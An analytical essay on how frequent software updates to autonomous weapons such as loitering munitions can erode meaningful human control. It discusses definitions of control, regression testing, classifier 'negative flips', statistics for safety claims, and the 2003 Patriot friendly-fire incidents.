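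Speed is often the whole purpose of such an upgrade, and against an incoming missile it saves lives. Because the developers have delivered the speed the customer asked for, the loss of time for judgment is easy to overlook. That loss is easy to measure, so an armed force that times its operators at work would find the problem with the three munitions. Reading the specification alone would not reveal it.

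### Limits of use

Other definitions base control on the limits that people set on a weapon's area of operation, duration of use and type of target. The weapon must keep to those limits, and they must be tight enough for the commander to foresee what could happen within them. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, explains that a weapon's mobility makes it harder for the operator to predict where and when it will attack. In a joint report for the ICRC and SIPRI, Boulanin and colleagues describe the same concern as a growing distance, in time, space and understanding, between a decision to use force and its consequences.

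Small updates can add up to a large increase in a munition's search area without any of them being examined. Suppose the area starts at 20 km², each monthly update widens it by 4% because users keep asking for a little more reach, and the armed force examines only updates that widen it by more than 5%. After twelve updates, the area is 20 × 1.04¹² ≈ 32 km², or 1.6 times the original, and the armed force has examined none of them.

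If the search time also grows by 4% a month, it rises from 20 minutes to 32. Area multiplied by time, a rough measure of how much could go wrong during a flight, then rises from 400 to about 1,025. If civilian radars switch on at a steady rate across the region, the commander must expect more than two and a half times as many to do so within the munition's reach.

The changes go unexamined because the armed force compares each version only with the one before it. If it compared each with the reviewed version, 1.0, the second update would already stand out, at 8.2% above it. The calculation also assumes that every change goes in the same direction. That is plausible if users always want more reach, but if some updates shrink the area, the changes will partly cancel out.

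The growth in search area from 20 to 32 km² does not prove that the commander has lost control, since in an empty desert the larger area may be just as easy to assess. It is hard to believe that any single 4% increase turns a controlled weapon into an uncontrolled one, and each month's reviewer can truthfully say that the new version hardly differs from the last. But after a year the munition searches an area that nobody has ever judged acceptable.

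Anyone can look up the area and the time. The type of target is harder to check, because retraining may change which signals the model classifies as air-defence radars while the specification still reads "air-defence radars only". The same order from the commander would then cover different objects.

### Someone to hold responsible

Definitions based on responsibility require that the commander, or some other identifiable person, knew enough and had enough influence to be blamed fairly. A commander signs for every launch, whichever software version the weapon is running, but the signature alone does not meet that requirement.

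Suppose version 1.9 destroys a civilian harbour radar and kills two technicians. The commander had relied on the original legal review. An analyst had added the signature of a similar military radar, developers had retrained the model on air force recordings, and testers had checked that it recognised the new radar. A named person had signed off each step, and everyone had acted reasonably on what they knew, but nobody knew enough to foresee the strike. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition probably fails, because it requires at least one person with a proper moral understanding of what the system does.

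As a weapon becomes more complex, more people contribute to what it does. Schwarz borrows the term "cognitive assemblage" from the literary scholar Katherine Hayles to describe networks where people and machines affect each other's decisions and it becomes unclear how to divide responsibility.

Wood would probably disagree, because a commander who launches version 1.9 without asking what has changed may, like Wood's blind shooter, be negligent but still in control. That seems right if the commander could have found out. If nobody knew that retraining had affected harbour radars, asking would not have helped. People may well discover this kind of erosion last, because who knew what tends to come up only when a death is investigated.

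### Sound processes

Some writers place control more in institutions than in the operator. Horowitz and Scharre include design, testing and training among their conditions for control. Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), an opinion piece by a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, asks in its full title whether the aim should be "meaningful human certification" instead of control. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that certification would reveal design choices before the government awards a contract, giving the military and Congress a shared basis for knowing where they can trust a system and under what conditions it will most likely fail.

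All this holds only for the version that went through the process. A certificate from before the contract describes the weapon as it was then. Anyone can tell that a certificate is out of date by comparing its version number with the munition's. But a different number does not show whether anything important has changed, and if the numbers differ every month, staff may start to ignore the mismatch.

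Growing complexity can weaken the process even if testers repeat it for every version. Wood suggests that users might switch individual sensors on or off to suit the surroundings, which is a sensible way to gain control. Suppose version 1.0 has three such switches and the testers try all 8 combinations. If each monthly update adds one more switch, version 1.12 has 15 switches and 32,768 combinations. Many of these will behave alike, so the testers don't need to try every one, but they need some reason to think the ones they skip are harmless. If they only rerun the original eight tests, the munition can pass every time while the tests cover less and less of what it can do.

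### When the standard itself moves

A weapon can also stay "under control" because people come to expect less of control. Bode, Watts and Hendrik Huelss argue that everyday military practice lowers expectations by changing norms, the often unwritten shared ideas of what is appropriate. Bode and Huelss (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control*, contrast deliberative practices, such as negotiating a treaty, with the routine work of developing, testing and using weapons. This routine work can settle what counts as normal before diplomats agree on anything. Bode (2023), in *Practice-Based and Public-Deliberative Normativity*, says that autonomous technologies already in weapons have shaped how states think about human control.

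Much of the evidence comes from air defence. Bode and Watts catalogued 28 systems, used by at least 60 states, and recorded their upgrades to see whether people had handed over more tasks to machines. They found that the handover had generally been gradual, and that operators had moved from active control to passive supervision. A history by the Washington think tank CNAS (2021) describes an early example in SAGE, a US air-defence computer network from the 1950s. Operators at first ordered the defences to engage a target, but later the network could send updates directly to the "shooters" with no person in between.

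Bode and Watts write that failures of air-defence systems, including the shooting down of airliners in 1988, 2014 and 2020, led to some changes in tactics but no fundamental reassessment. They also quote a 2020 document in which even the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots said that Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome seem to remain within the bounds of meaningful human control. Bode and Huelss add that states keep such weapons out of the UN debate by calling them "semi-autonomous" or "legacy systems". If accepted practice becomes looser, a definition derived from it, such as Horowitz and Scharre's, will become looser too.

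Loitering munitions provide a second body of evidence. In *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, Bode and Watts (2023) examined 24 of them. The earliest were large and targeted radars, but since the early 2010s manufacturers have developed smaller ones for infantry and special forces. Fourteen of the 24 can carry a fragmentation warhead for use against people, and manufacturers advertise some for fighting in cities. In *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, Bode (2025) concludes that states now appear to accept a reduced form of human control as appropriate. In Bode's view, nobody intended this, and it came about through decades of small decisions.

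The evidence is better for changes in weapons than for changes in standards, but much of it comes from manufacturers, who have reasons to exaggerate. A 2023 post on the ICRC's blog quotes the head of AeroVironment, which makes the Switchblade munitions, as saying that the technology for a fully autonomous mission "pretty much exists today". The Turkish company STM advertised an autonomous mode for its Kargu-2 drone. But after a UN panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used the drone autonomously, STM insisted that an operator fully performs the drone's missions, as Bode recounts.

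Bode and Watts acknowledge these problems. They describe their air-defence entries as "more indicative rather than as definite", partly because they do not know the rules crews operate under. For loitering munitions, they say they "cannot claim to know" whether armed forces use the autonomous functions in practice. Ruigrok reports that Bode's team has tried to fill the gaps by talking privately to officials and by comparing military systems with similar civilian ones. The team has also learned a good deal from major failures, because people speak more openly after them. But the four air-defence systems that Bode and Watts studied in detail had all been involved in disasters, so these cases can show how supervision fails but not how often it works.

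Their own catalogue also contains a counter-example. Manufacturers advertise most existing loitering munitions as having a human in the loop who can call off the strike, whereas the older Harpy could attack without human intervention after launch. A steady decline in standards should have produced the opposite. The acceptance of Phalanx may not involve a lower standard either, because shooting at missiles over open sea puts few civilians at risk. To prove that a standard had changed, researchers would need to find institutions accepting something they had previously rejected in similar circumstances. Bode, Huelss and Watts make such a shift plausible but don't quite establish it. They also don't consider it inevitable, since governments can still decide what they will accept.

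For the example munition, a moving standard would make the small steps harder to undo. After a year of flying over 32 km², crews and reviewers may consider that normal. When version 2.0 comes up for a full legal review, the reviewers may approve 32 km² and make it the new baseline. Comparing every update with the reviewed version would not reveal the growth from 20 km², because the reviewed version has changed too. It would help if the first reviewers had recorded why they thought 20 km² was acceptable.

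### Updates that add control

Updates can also strengthen control, as the fix to the munition's 20-minute clock did. Another update might mark hospitals on the operator's map or shrink the search area. An update could even make the munition wait for approval instead of allowing a veto, which would bring it closer to what Amoroso and Tamburrini want. The Royal Air Force's modification of the Brimstone missile was a change of this sort.

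This objection is strongest for definitions based on limits or on time to intervene, because people can measure a smaller area or an earlier warning. It has some force for definitions based on responsibility if developers keep a good record of who changed what and why. It is weaker for definitions based on understanding or on sound processes, because even an improvement gives operators something new to learn, and a certificate for the old version doesn't cover it.

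Examples of improved control count against the stronger view, close to Schwarz's, that greater complexity steadily reduces human control. They are consistent with the erosion argument, which is only that control can be lost. In practice, the same update may improve control in one way and reduce it in another. For example, a new display could give the operator better information about the target but take longer to read.

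An update can also weaken human control while reducing the software's errors. Suppose that in 100 alerts version 1.0 wrongly selects a civilian radar as a target four times, always a weather radar near an airport. The operators know this weakness and veto three of the four attacks, so one civilian radar is hit. Version 1.1 makes only two such errors in 100 alerts, but in unfamiliar places, and the operators, who have come to trust it, catch neither. Two civilian radars are hit instead of one, even though the software makes half as many errors. If new training enabled the operators to catch both errors, no civilian radars would be hit and version 1.1 would be the safer weapon, so the outcome depends on the people as much as on the software.

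### Whether predicting the effects is enough

Another objection is that commanders don't need to know how a weapon works inside, as long as they can predict what it will do. In an example from Devitt, an expert archer has meaningful control over an arrow by sensing the wind and shooting during a lull, which takes skill but no knowledge of aerodynamics. Wood adopts a distinction from Sean Welsh between the "policy loop", in which people define the rules a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. Wood argues that control depends on having competent people in the policy loop. Wood also imagines a thermostat that uses machine learning to estimate how warm its owner feels. The owner still controls the thermostat without knowing how it makes that estimate.

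If Wood is right, complexity is not a problem in itself. A model with millions of parameters is no worse than ten written rules if its users can predict its effects equally well. This keeps definitions based on understanding workable, because people need to understand less, and it fits definitions based on limits of use. It also fits the working standard from Boulanin and colleagues, at least the part about being reasonably certain of the weapon's effects. It does not help anyone who thinks a person must be able to intervene. Bode and Watts would not accept it either, because they judge control by what operators can do at the point of use.

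Predictions need evidence, and an update can make that evidence out of date. Wood compares autonomous weapons to grenades, whose users have control even though they cannot predict where each fragment will go. But soldiers can rely on experience with grenades because next year's will scatter fragments in much the same way as this year's, whereas they can't assume a retrained model will behave like the previous version. Wood rules out weapons that learn in the field, on the grounds that people must have ultimate control over the program. Monthly retraining by the manufacturer is different because developers can test each version before they release it, but the difference is small for a commander who never sees the test results.

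The post *Autonomous control is human control*, on the ICRC blog, offers a more radical defence. If a weapon is under human control because people wrote its software, no update could take it out of human control, because people write the updates too. This would defeat the erosion argument under all five kinds of definition, but destroying the harbour radar would then count as an exercise of human control, although nobody intended or foresaw it. The post avoids this result by also requiring that the operation follow the commander's intent and the law, but someone then has to check whether version 1.12 still meets that requirement.

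## Testing whether an update has changed the weapon's behaviour

People can lose control of a weapon without noticing only if nobody tests the new version well enough to find the change. If developers have retrained the example munition's model and want to release version 1.5, testers can use version 1.0 as the baseline. They can rerun the tests it passed, test whatever is new, repeat the tests in changed conditions, and compare the two versions' errors case by case. Firlej and Taeihagh count such work as a form of human control, "control-by-design", because US policy relies on rigorous testing to make autonomous weapons function properly.

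### The baseline and the old tests

Testers compare each update with the reviewed version, 1.0, rather than with the previous update, so that small monthly changes cannot add up unnoticed. Besides version 1.0's test report, they need the trained model itself, the target data, the onboard computer and the munition's response to every test case. Developers may be unable to rebuild the model later, because the same training data can produce different models on different runs, as the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) warns in its rules for testing AI-enabled systems. If testers can still run version 1.0, they can also see how it responds to new test cases.

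Next they rerun the old tests. Engineers call this regression testing, because a "regression" is something that used to work and no longer does. They would check that the munition stays inside its 20 km², stops searching after 20 minutes even if the radio link drops, gives the operator the full 30 seconds, obeys a veto and ignores a library of recorded civilian radars. Computers can run many of these tests overnight, and the manual requires test organisations to automate regression tests as far as possible.

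Janes (2025) reports that in February 2024 a multinational team halted tests of new software for the F-35 fighter because the software was unstable and had four serious deficiencies. Many of these deficiencies affected functions that had worked in earlier versions. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, took this as a sign of "insufficient integration and regression testing". Bloomberg's *F-35 Software Upgrades 'Stagnated' as Jets Fly Iran Missions* (2026) reports DOT&E's finding that the jet's most recent upgrade was "predominately unusable" for most of 2025. The F-35 is piloted rather than autonomous, but its history shows that even a very well-funded programme can break old functions while adding new ones.

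### New functions and changed conditions

Suppose version 1.5 also adds a category for a radar that the enemy has just brought into service. Testers must check that the munition recognises it and doesn't mistake similar civilian radars for it. They must also retest the old categories, because adding a new one can make the munition worse at recognising them. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, replaced an image classifier with one that had to recognise more kinds of object. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the error rate for the old categories rose from 25.6% to 28.4%. A classifier gives every category a score and picks the highest. With more categories, the gap between the right category's score and the next highest tends to shrink, so a slight shift in the scores can change the answer.

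The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends System-Theoretic Process Analysis to find out what else could go wrong. Analysts draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. For every command, they then consider what would happen if it never came, came when it shouldn't, came at the wrong time, or lasted too long or too short. For example, a veto might reach the munition too late in its dive. In an example from the guidebook, experts applied the method to an uncrewed aircraft that was flown by a neural network and had already gone through the mandatory safety processes. They found 50 more safety-critical issues, including ambiguous handovers between human and machine, and made 49 changes to the flight-test procedures.

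Armed forces also use weapons in ways that nobody planned. The guidebook describes the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb built for static targets such as buildings. Crews later learned to use it against moving vehicles. An autonomous weapon may have no crew to make that adjustment, so testers have to find out whether the weapon itself can cope. If version 1.0 was tested only inland and commanders now want to use the munition on a coast, much about how it will behave there is untested, even if the software hasn't changed.

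An update can also make a model easier to fool in ways that ordinary test scores miss. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes how a new model may still classify an image correctly but have become easier to fool with a small, deliberate alteration. An enemy is likely to look for such alterations, so testers should give the old and new versions the same jammed, noisy and disguised signals.

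### Comparing errors case by case

In a hypothetical test, versions 1.0 and 1.5 process the same 10,000 images, each made from a recorded radar signal. Version 1.0 makes 500 errors and version 1.5 makes 300. Based on these totals alone, version 1.5 could have introduced anywhere from 0 to 300 new errors. Comparing the results image by image shows that it fixed 350 old errors and made 150 new ones. The table divides these hypothetical errors into military radars that the munition would miss and civilian radars that it would attack.

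| | All errors | Missed military radars | False attacks on civilian radars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 500 | 470 | 30 |
| Old errors fixed | −350 | −340 | −10 |
| New errors | +150 | +110 | +40 |
| Version 1.5 | 300 | 240 | 60 |

The update reduces errors by 40% but doubles false attacks. An average error rate does not show this because it counts a missed target and an attack on a civilian radar equally. If all 40 new false attacks are on harbour radars, which version 1.0 always classified correctly, they occur in cases where operators have learned to trust the weapon.

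*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) calls a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong a "negative flip". It defines the negative flip rate as the share of all test cases that are negative flips, here 150 out of 10,000, or 1.5%. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides only by the cases that the old model got right, which gives 150 out of 9,500, or about 1.6%. The difference is small here but would be large if the old model had been inaccurate.

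Flips from right to wrong occur even when developers change almost nothing. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers that had the same design and training data and differed only in the random numbers used to start training. Both were right on 78.3% of the images, but they disagreed on 10.4%. If the disagreements split evenly between gains and losses, replacing one model with the other would turn 5.2% of the images from right to wrong without changing average accuracy. Training can produce many models that are about equally accurate on average but make different mistakes. Even when Yan and colleagues replaced an early image classifier with a far more accurate one, about 3% of the images went from right to wrong.

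### Training a new version to keep the old successes

Developers can reduce flips with a method that Yan and colleagues call focal distillation. It penalises the new model for departing from the old model's outputs, especially on examples that the old model classified correctly. On ImageNet, this cut the flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35% and hardly changed the error rate. Averaging the outputs of many separately trained models cut the flip rate to 1.70%, but took about 15 times as many parameters, which could be too many for the computer in a small munition. The flip rate rose from 7.8% to 11.1% on a collection of wildlife photographs when Yan and colleagues tried the more obvious method of giving more weight in training to the examples that the old model got right.

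For updates that add categories, Ricci and colleagues lowered the flip rate on ImageNet from 9.15% to about 6% by protecting the gap between the old categories and competing categories. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports that retraining on the old and new data together is not enough on its own, and proposes blending the parameters of the old and new models.

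Predicting which cases will flip is harder. In August 2026 Sheng and Lu published tests of six updates to language models, all of which had raised average accuracy. They looked for warning signs measurable during use, such as low confidence or a large shift between the two versions' outputs. No sign worked best for every task and update. They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. This repaired some flips but lost some of the new model's correct answers, and only one of the three cases they describe showed a clear net gain.

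A munition could carry both versions and attack only when both classify the signal as a military radar. With the invented figures, false attacks would fall to the 20 that both versions make, fewer than either makes alone. But the munition would miss 580 military radars, because it would miss every one that either version misses. An armed force that cares most about avoiding civilian harm might accept those misses.

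These results come from photographs and text, and the rates may differ for radar signals. None of the methods that Yan, Ricci and their colleagues tested eliminated flips. Even a rate of 2.35% means 235 new errors in 10,000 images, more than in the worked example.

### How many trials a safety claim needs

Comparing versions shows what has changed, but it doesn't show how often the munition will attack something it shouldn't. Testers cannot take that rate from the 10,000 images if they chose many of them for being difficult. Suppose the armed force wants to claim that the munition attacks fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the civilian radars it encounters. One trial is then one such encounter, of the kind to expect in use. The number of trials follows in four steps:

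1. Assume the worst case that the claim is meant to exclude, a true rate of exactly 1 in 1,000. The munition then gets through one trial without a false attack with probability 0.999.
2. If the trials are independent, it gets through n of them with probability 0.999ⁿ.
3. For 95% confidence, a munition this bad must have at most a 5% chance of a clean record, so 0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05.
4. Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

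To show with 95% confidence that an updated weapon makes a false attack in no more than 1 in 1,000 trials, testers need about 3,000 trials without a false attack. The number of trials needed is roughly 3 divided by the claimed rate, so a claim of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000. If one false attack occurs, testers need about 4,740 trials in total to support the 1 in 1,000 claim.

A test result applies only to the version tested. If testers can't carry any evidence over from one version to the next, twelve updates a year require about 36,000 trials, or 3,000 for each update. With one trial per 20-minute flight, that is 12,000 hours of flying, more than the 8,760 hours in a year.

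A good version can also fail the test. If its true rate of false attacks is 1 in 10,000, ten times better than required, the munition still has only a 74% chance of completing 3,000 trials without one. The chance that twelve such versions all pass at the first attempt is under 3%. Testers who want to avoid rejecting good updates would need even longer tests that allow a few false attacks.

Large numbers of recordings may not solve the problem. If 3,000 recordings come from just 30 radars and the munition treats all signals from one radar alike, the testers have about 30 independent trials. A test with no false attacks then rules out only false-attack rates above roughly 1 in 10. If testers reuse the same recordings every month, developers who know which ones the last version failed can train the next version to pass them. Under the Department of Defense manual, testers must therefore keep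 an independent set of test data that they don't share with the developers, and this set is expected to grow over time.

### When testers can reuse old evidence

Testers can nearly always reuse old test cases, but they cannot always rely on the old results. Those results are still good evidence if the update could not have affected the behaviour in question. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends "code isolation", in which developers keep critical software separate from the rest. Testers can then run a small test for non-critical changes and the full test for critical ones. For example, they do not need to repeat 3,000 trials of target recognition after an update that changes only the format of the maintenance log.

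This depends on the modules really being separate. The guidebook warns that dividing a system into modules can hide growing dependencies between them, so that a fault in one spreads to others. It also depends on what people consider critical. A new colour for the operator's alert may look harmless to a software engineer, but the operator could lose several of the 30 seconds because of it. Even an identical trained model may need new tests if it moves to another onboard computer, because developers may have to compress or convert it to run there.

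Some updates can only make the munition attack less often. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes an addition to an AI model that can withhold the model's answers but not change them. A similar addition to the munition could call off an attack but never start one. The earlier evidence about false attacks would still hold, but testers would need to measure how many military radars the munition now fails to attack.

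For small code fixes, testers can also combine the old version's test results with a comparison of the two versions. Whenever the new version makes a false attack, either the old version would have made it too or the two versions disagree. The new version's false-attack rate therefore cannot exceed the old version's rate plus the rate of disagreement. Suppose version 1.0 passed 3,000 trials in the air, and version 1.1 gives the same answers as version 1.0 on 3,000 independent recordings of similar encounters. Testers can then be at least 90% confident that version 1.1's rate is below 2 in 1,000, which is a weaker claim than the original but much cheaper to establish because it needs no more flights. This method would rarely work for a retrained model, since even Yan and colleagues' near-identical classifiers disagreed on about one image in ten.

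### What simulation can replace

Simulation is the only practical way to run tens of thousands of trials a year. Testers can put the old and new software versions through exactly the same flight, include situations too dangerous or rare to stage, and connect the munition's real computer to artificial signals. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) states that live testing in all combat scenarios is "simply not feasible", and that people must keep checking simulations against physical tests.

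Running more trials cannot correct a mistake in the simulation. If the simulation misrepresents 1 encounter in 100, even a million runs without a false attack won't establish a false-attack rate below 1 in 1,000. Enemy equipment is especially hard to represent. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* reports that rival states develop weapons faster than testers can produce validated, detailed models of them. Recent programmes for electronic warfare on ships had only two threat models that the intelligence community had validated.

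Live tests also miss some combat conditions. Safety rules limit what testers can do on a range, and there may be too few transmitters to imitate a crowded battlefield. In combat, the enemy also changes tactics to defeat the weapon. Cools and Maathuis (2024), in *Trust or Bust*, reviewed 45 articles and concluded that nobody can fully assure the reliability of autonomous weapons, because their parts interact unpredictably and they meet unexpected situations. CNAS (2025) points out that good technical scores may not mean good performance in operations.

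Testers can narrow these gaps by collecting data after the weapon enters service, as the guidebook recommends. This is harder for the example munition than for a drone that returns, because the munition destroys its recorder when it strikes. It would have to transmit its data before impact, and someone would still have to establish what it hit.

### What the Pentagon's testers report

US rules formally cover much of this process. The Department of Defense manual requires evaluation of changes from model updates, a plan that defines when a fielded system needs new tests, and support for returning to an earlier version if problems appear. But the manual excludes reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. The department's 2025 guidebook calls for continuous testing throughout a system's life, but acknowledges that current policy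 does not always support this, that contracts may not provide for it, and that such testing becomes harder as systems grow.

In practice, DOT&E judged the testing adequate for only 16 of the 26 systems it evaluated in fiscal year 2025, partly adequate for six and inadequate for four. This was partly because the systems tested did not represent those in the field, and the office recommended completing tests with the software that forces will use. The figures cover all kinds of military systems, so they don't show how often an AI update goes untested, but they suggest that monthly full tests would strain an organisation that already struggles with single ones.

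The testers also lack people and equipment. *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (Bertuca, 2025) reported in January 2025 that they did not have the facilities, tools or expertise to evaluate major weapons against emerging technologies such as AI. DOT&E's more recent account still lists a need for experts who can quantify the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems, and the office plans to study the effect of recent staff cuts.

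DOT&E intends to overhaul test policy and manuals as part of a wider effort to field weapons faster. It wants to combine the manufacturer's tests with the government's and to use data from early operations. This could suit a munition with monthly updates, because independent testers would see each version sooner. But some of the evidence about a version would arrive only after forces had begun to use it.

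## Checking whether operators still understand the weapon

Someone has to check the operators as well as test the software, because an operator with 30 seconds to veto an attack acts on what they remember of the software. If version 1.5 of the example munition has passed every test but its operator still expects it to behave like version 1.0, the veto may be of little use. The US Army's Patriot air-defence system shows what can happen when an armed force upgrades a weapon for twenty years and pays too little attention to its crews.

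### Three friendly-fire incidents in 2003

In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of the Patriot missile system, describes a semi-automatic mode, in which the system fires only if an operator authorises it, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. The automatic logic came from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was much less to confuse with a missile. When the Army fielded the Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use automatic mode. Upgrades from 1988 onwards allowed the Patriot to engage short-range ballistic missiles, which leave too little time for a person to take part in every step. Crews used automatic mode against such missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. The Army was so pleased with the results that it came to rely on this mode, and it reduced the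 training and experience level of its crews.

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews' task was to stop ballistic missiles. They could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

The first incident happened over Kuwait at 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, when a British Tornado was returning to base. As it began its descent, its flight path met the Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the Patriot crew saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the battery sent an electronic "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query and got no reply. The Tornado's IFF equipment had most likely lost power without any warning in the cockpit. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United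 States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery and lacked a full picture of the airspace. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

The British inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), an earlier study by Hawley, puts the decision time at less than 10 seconds. Neither account explains the difference. A crew with a minute could have waited a little, which may not have been possible in 10 seconds. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigators found no negligence.

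Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at it, but nobody was hurt. In *Machine Failing* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding writes that pilots already feared flying near Patriots because the radars locked on to their aircraft so often.

After the Tornado's loss, commanders told crews to keep their launchers on standby so that targets would be checked again before any launch, but they left the system in automatic mode. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track, which the Patriot classified as a ballistic missile. Two batteries and a command centre reported it, and each report made the other units "increasingly confident", according to the official summary quoted in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). The three reports may have been much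 weaker evidence than three independent sightings because, as Ding explains, Patriot radars could create such "ghost tracks" when they stood close together and followed the same aircraft.

According to Hawley, an officer at the command centre then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer meant only to prepare, but in automatic mode a launcher fires as soon as it becomes ready. There was no ballistic missile to hit. The interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the pilot died. The Post, following the official summary, reports that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. If Hawley is right, nobody meant to give an order to fire. The standby rule was supposed to add human control, but it also meant that an order to make launchers ready could fire them, even though the software had not changed.

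### How much the upgrades explain

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, judged the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any damage. The board attributed the friendly-fire incidents to three shortfalls. First, identification friend or foe (IFF) worked very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Second, air-defence systems did not share what they detected, so a battery could be "very much alone". Third, the Patriot's displays, software and procedures suited a heavy missile attack. Its protocol was largely automatic and operators were trained to trust it, but there were some 41,000 friendly flights and nine enemy missiles.

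These figures help explain how a weapon can seem reliable to its crews and still be dangerous. Two shootings in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,500. By the earlier rule of thumb (three divided by the claimed rate), testers would need around 60,000 encounters without an error to show that the rate was below one in 20,000. Yet US Patriots engaged targets only 11 times in the war, so the two shootings were 18% of their engagements. A crew could work for months without seeing a mistake, and then find that a good share of the decisions it had to make were wrong.

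Hawley puts much of the blame on the upgrades, though not for introducing a bug. Operational tests had shown that the Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but later software did not fully fix this, and operator training did not cover it. Meanwhile, each upgrade added some automation, and the crews' work changed "by degrees" from operating the weapon to supervising it. Hawley's team reviewed two decades of the Army's human-factors assessments and found that assessors had kept examining controls and displays as if the Patriot were still a manual system. Assessors often dismissed problems with human performance as training matters to fix later, and most were never fixed. *Not by Widgets Alone*, in Armed Forces Journal, reports the Army laboratory's finding that the main human shortfall was "loss of effective control".

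Hawley isn't a neutral witness, because the Army ignored a 1992 paper in which he warned about automatic mode. But the Defense Science Board reached much the same conclusion and called for more operator control through combined changes to software, displays and training.

Ding traces the problem to the traditional way of buying military software, in which operators get to comment only near the end, when it is too late to change the design. On this account, better training would have helped only a little, because even experienced crews had very little time or information with which to overrule the machine. Americans for Responsible Innovation similarly argues that once forces field a system, "the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed". The Patriot's history only partly fits this claim. After 1984 the Army went from avoiding automatic mode to relying on it, cut the crews' training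 and then introduced the standby rule. These changes all altered the conditions for oversight without requiring a new design.

The two fatal incidents also had different causes. In the Tornado case, the British inquiry criticised the criteria in the Patriot's computer for covering anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. Narrower criteria might well have saved the aircraft, so part of the problem was a missing update. Ding describes a worse case from 1991, when a timing error that built up over long hours of use stopped a Patriot from intercepting a missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Saudi Arabia. Engineers had already written a fix, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long.

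After the false track appeared, problems with the interface and training were the main causes of the F/A-18's loss. The officer either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot what "ready" would do in that mode. The officer was missing one fact about the system, and a short quiz that morning might have exposed the gap. Quizzes could help in such cases even though Ding is probably right that no amount of practice lets people overrule a classifier in a few seconds with no other information.

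No inquiry traced either shooting to a fault introduced by a particular new version. The upgrades had made the crews supervisors, and their training and displays prepared them badly for that job. The broken IFF and missing radio equipment then removed the other chances to catch the error. In their study of air-defence failures, Bode and Watts object to explaining such events as "human error", because that leaves out how the technology had already limited what the human could do. Bode adds that automation leaves operators with almost nothing to do for long periods and then far too much. This seems a fair description of the Patriot crews, but an armed force couldn't use it to determine which of them would cope better after a week's training.

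### The software that was supposed to fix it

More direct evidence that an update can leave operators underprepared comes from after the war. The Army developed a new Patriot version, Post-Deployment Build 6, to correct many of the deficiencies that had contributed to the shootings. Hawley's team watched a unit prepare for the new version's operational test in 2005 and 2006. The unit completed its scheduled training events, but individuals and crews did not reach the required level of performance. During the test, friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent". Army evaluators concluded that the new version demanded more of its operators than the Army's training standard provided, but the request to release the software mostly left this out.

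The test shows that a human problem can persist after an armed force issues a software fix for it. It does not show that the new version was worse than the old one, because poorly trained crews might have done just as badly with either. The U.S. Army said in December 2004 that its improvements combined hardware, software and new tactics, and Hawley acknowledges real progress since then. Trainees now practise incidents like those of 2003 and learn to question the Patriot's classifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that training was not much longer than before, that crews moved on before they became proficient, and that similar incidents still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script.

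Frequent updates need not have this effect. Ding describes how an Air Force software team repaired an overloaded flight-planning tool in 12 hours during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, while liaison officers asked its users what they needed. That was a planning tool in a single operation, and a mistake would have diverted an aircraft rather than killed a pilot. Still, developers and users who talk every day probably have a better chance of keeping up with each other than a contractor and a crew who meet at the final test.

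### When a better update makes the team worse

The Patriot's history involves too many causes to show how an update alone affects a system's users, but an early experiment isolated that effect. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Gagan Bansal, Besmira Nushi and colleagues had online participants play a game in which they judged whether objects were defective. A simulated AI recommended an answer, and participants could either accept it or do the work themselves. Accepting a wrong recommendation lost them much more than accepting a right one earned. The AI's mistakes followed a pattern, such as always being wrong about objects of a certain colour and shape, so participants could learn when not to trust it.

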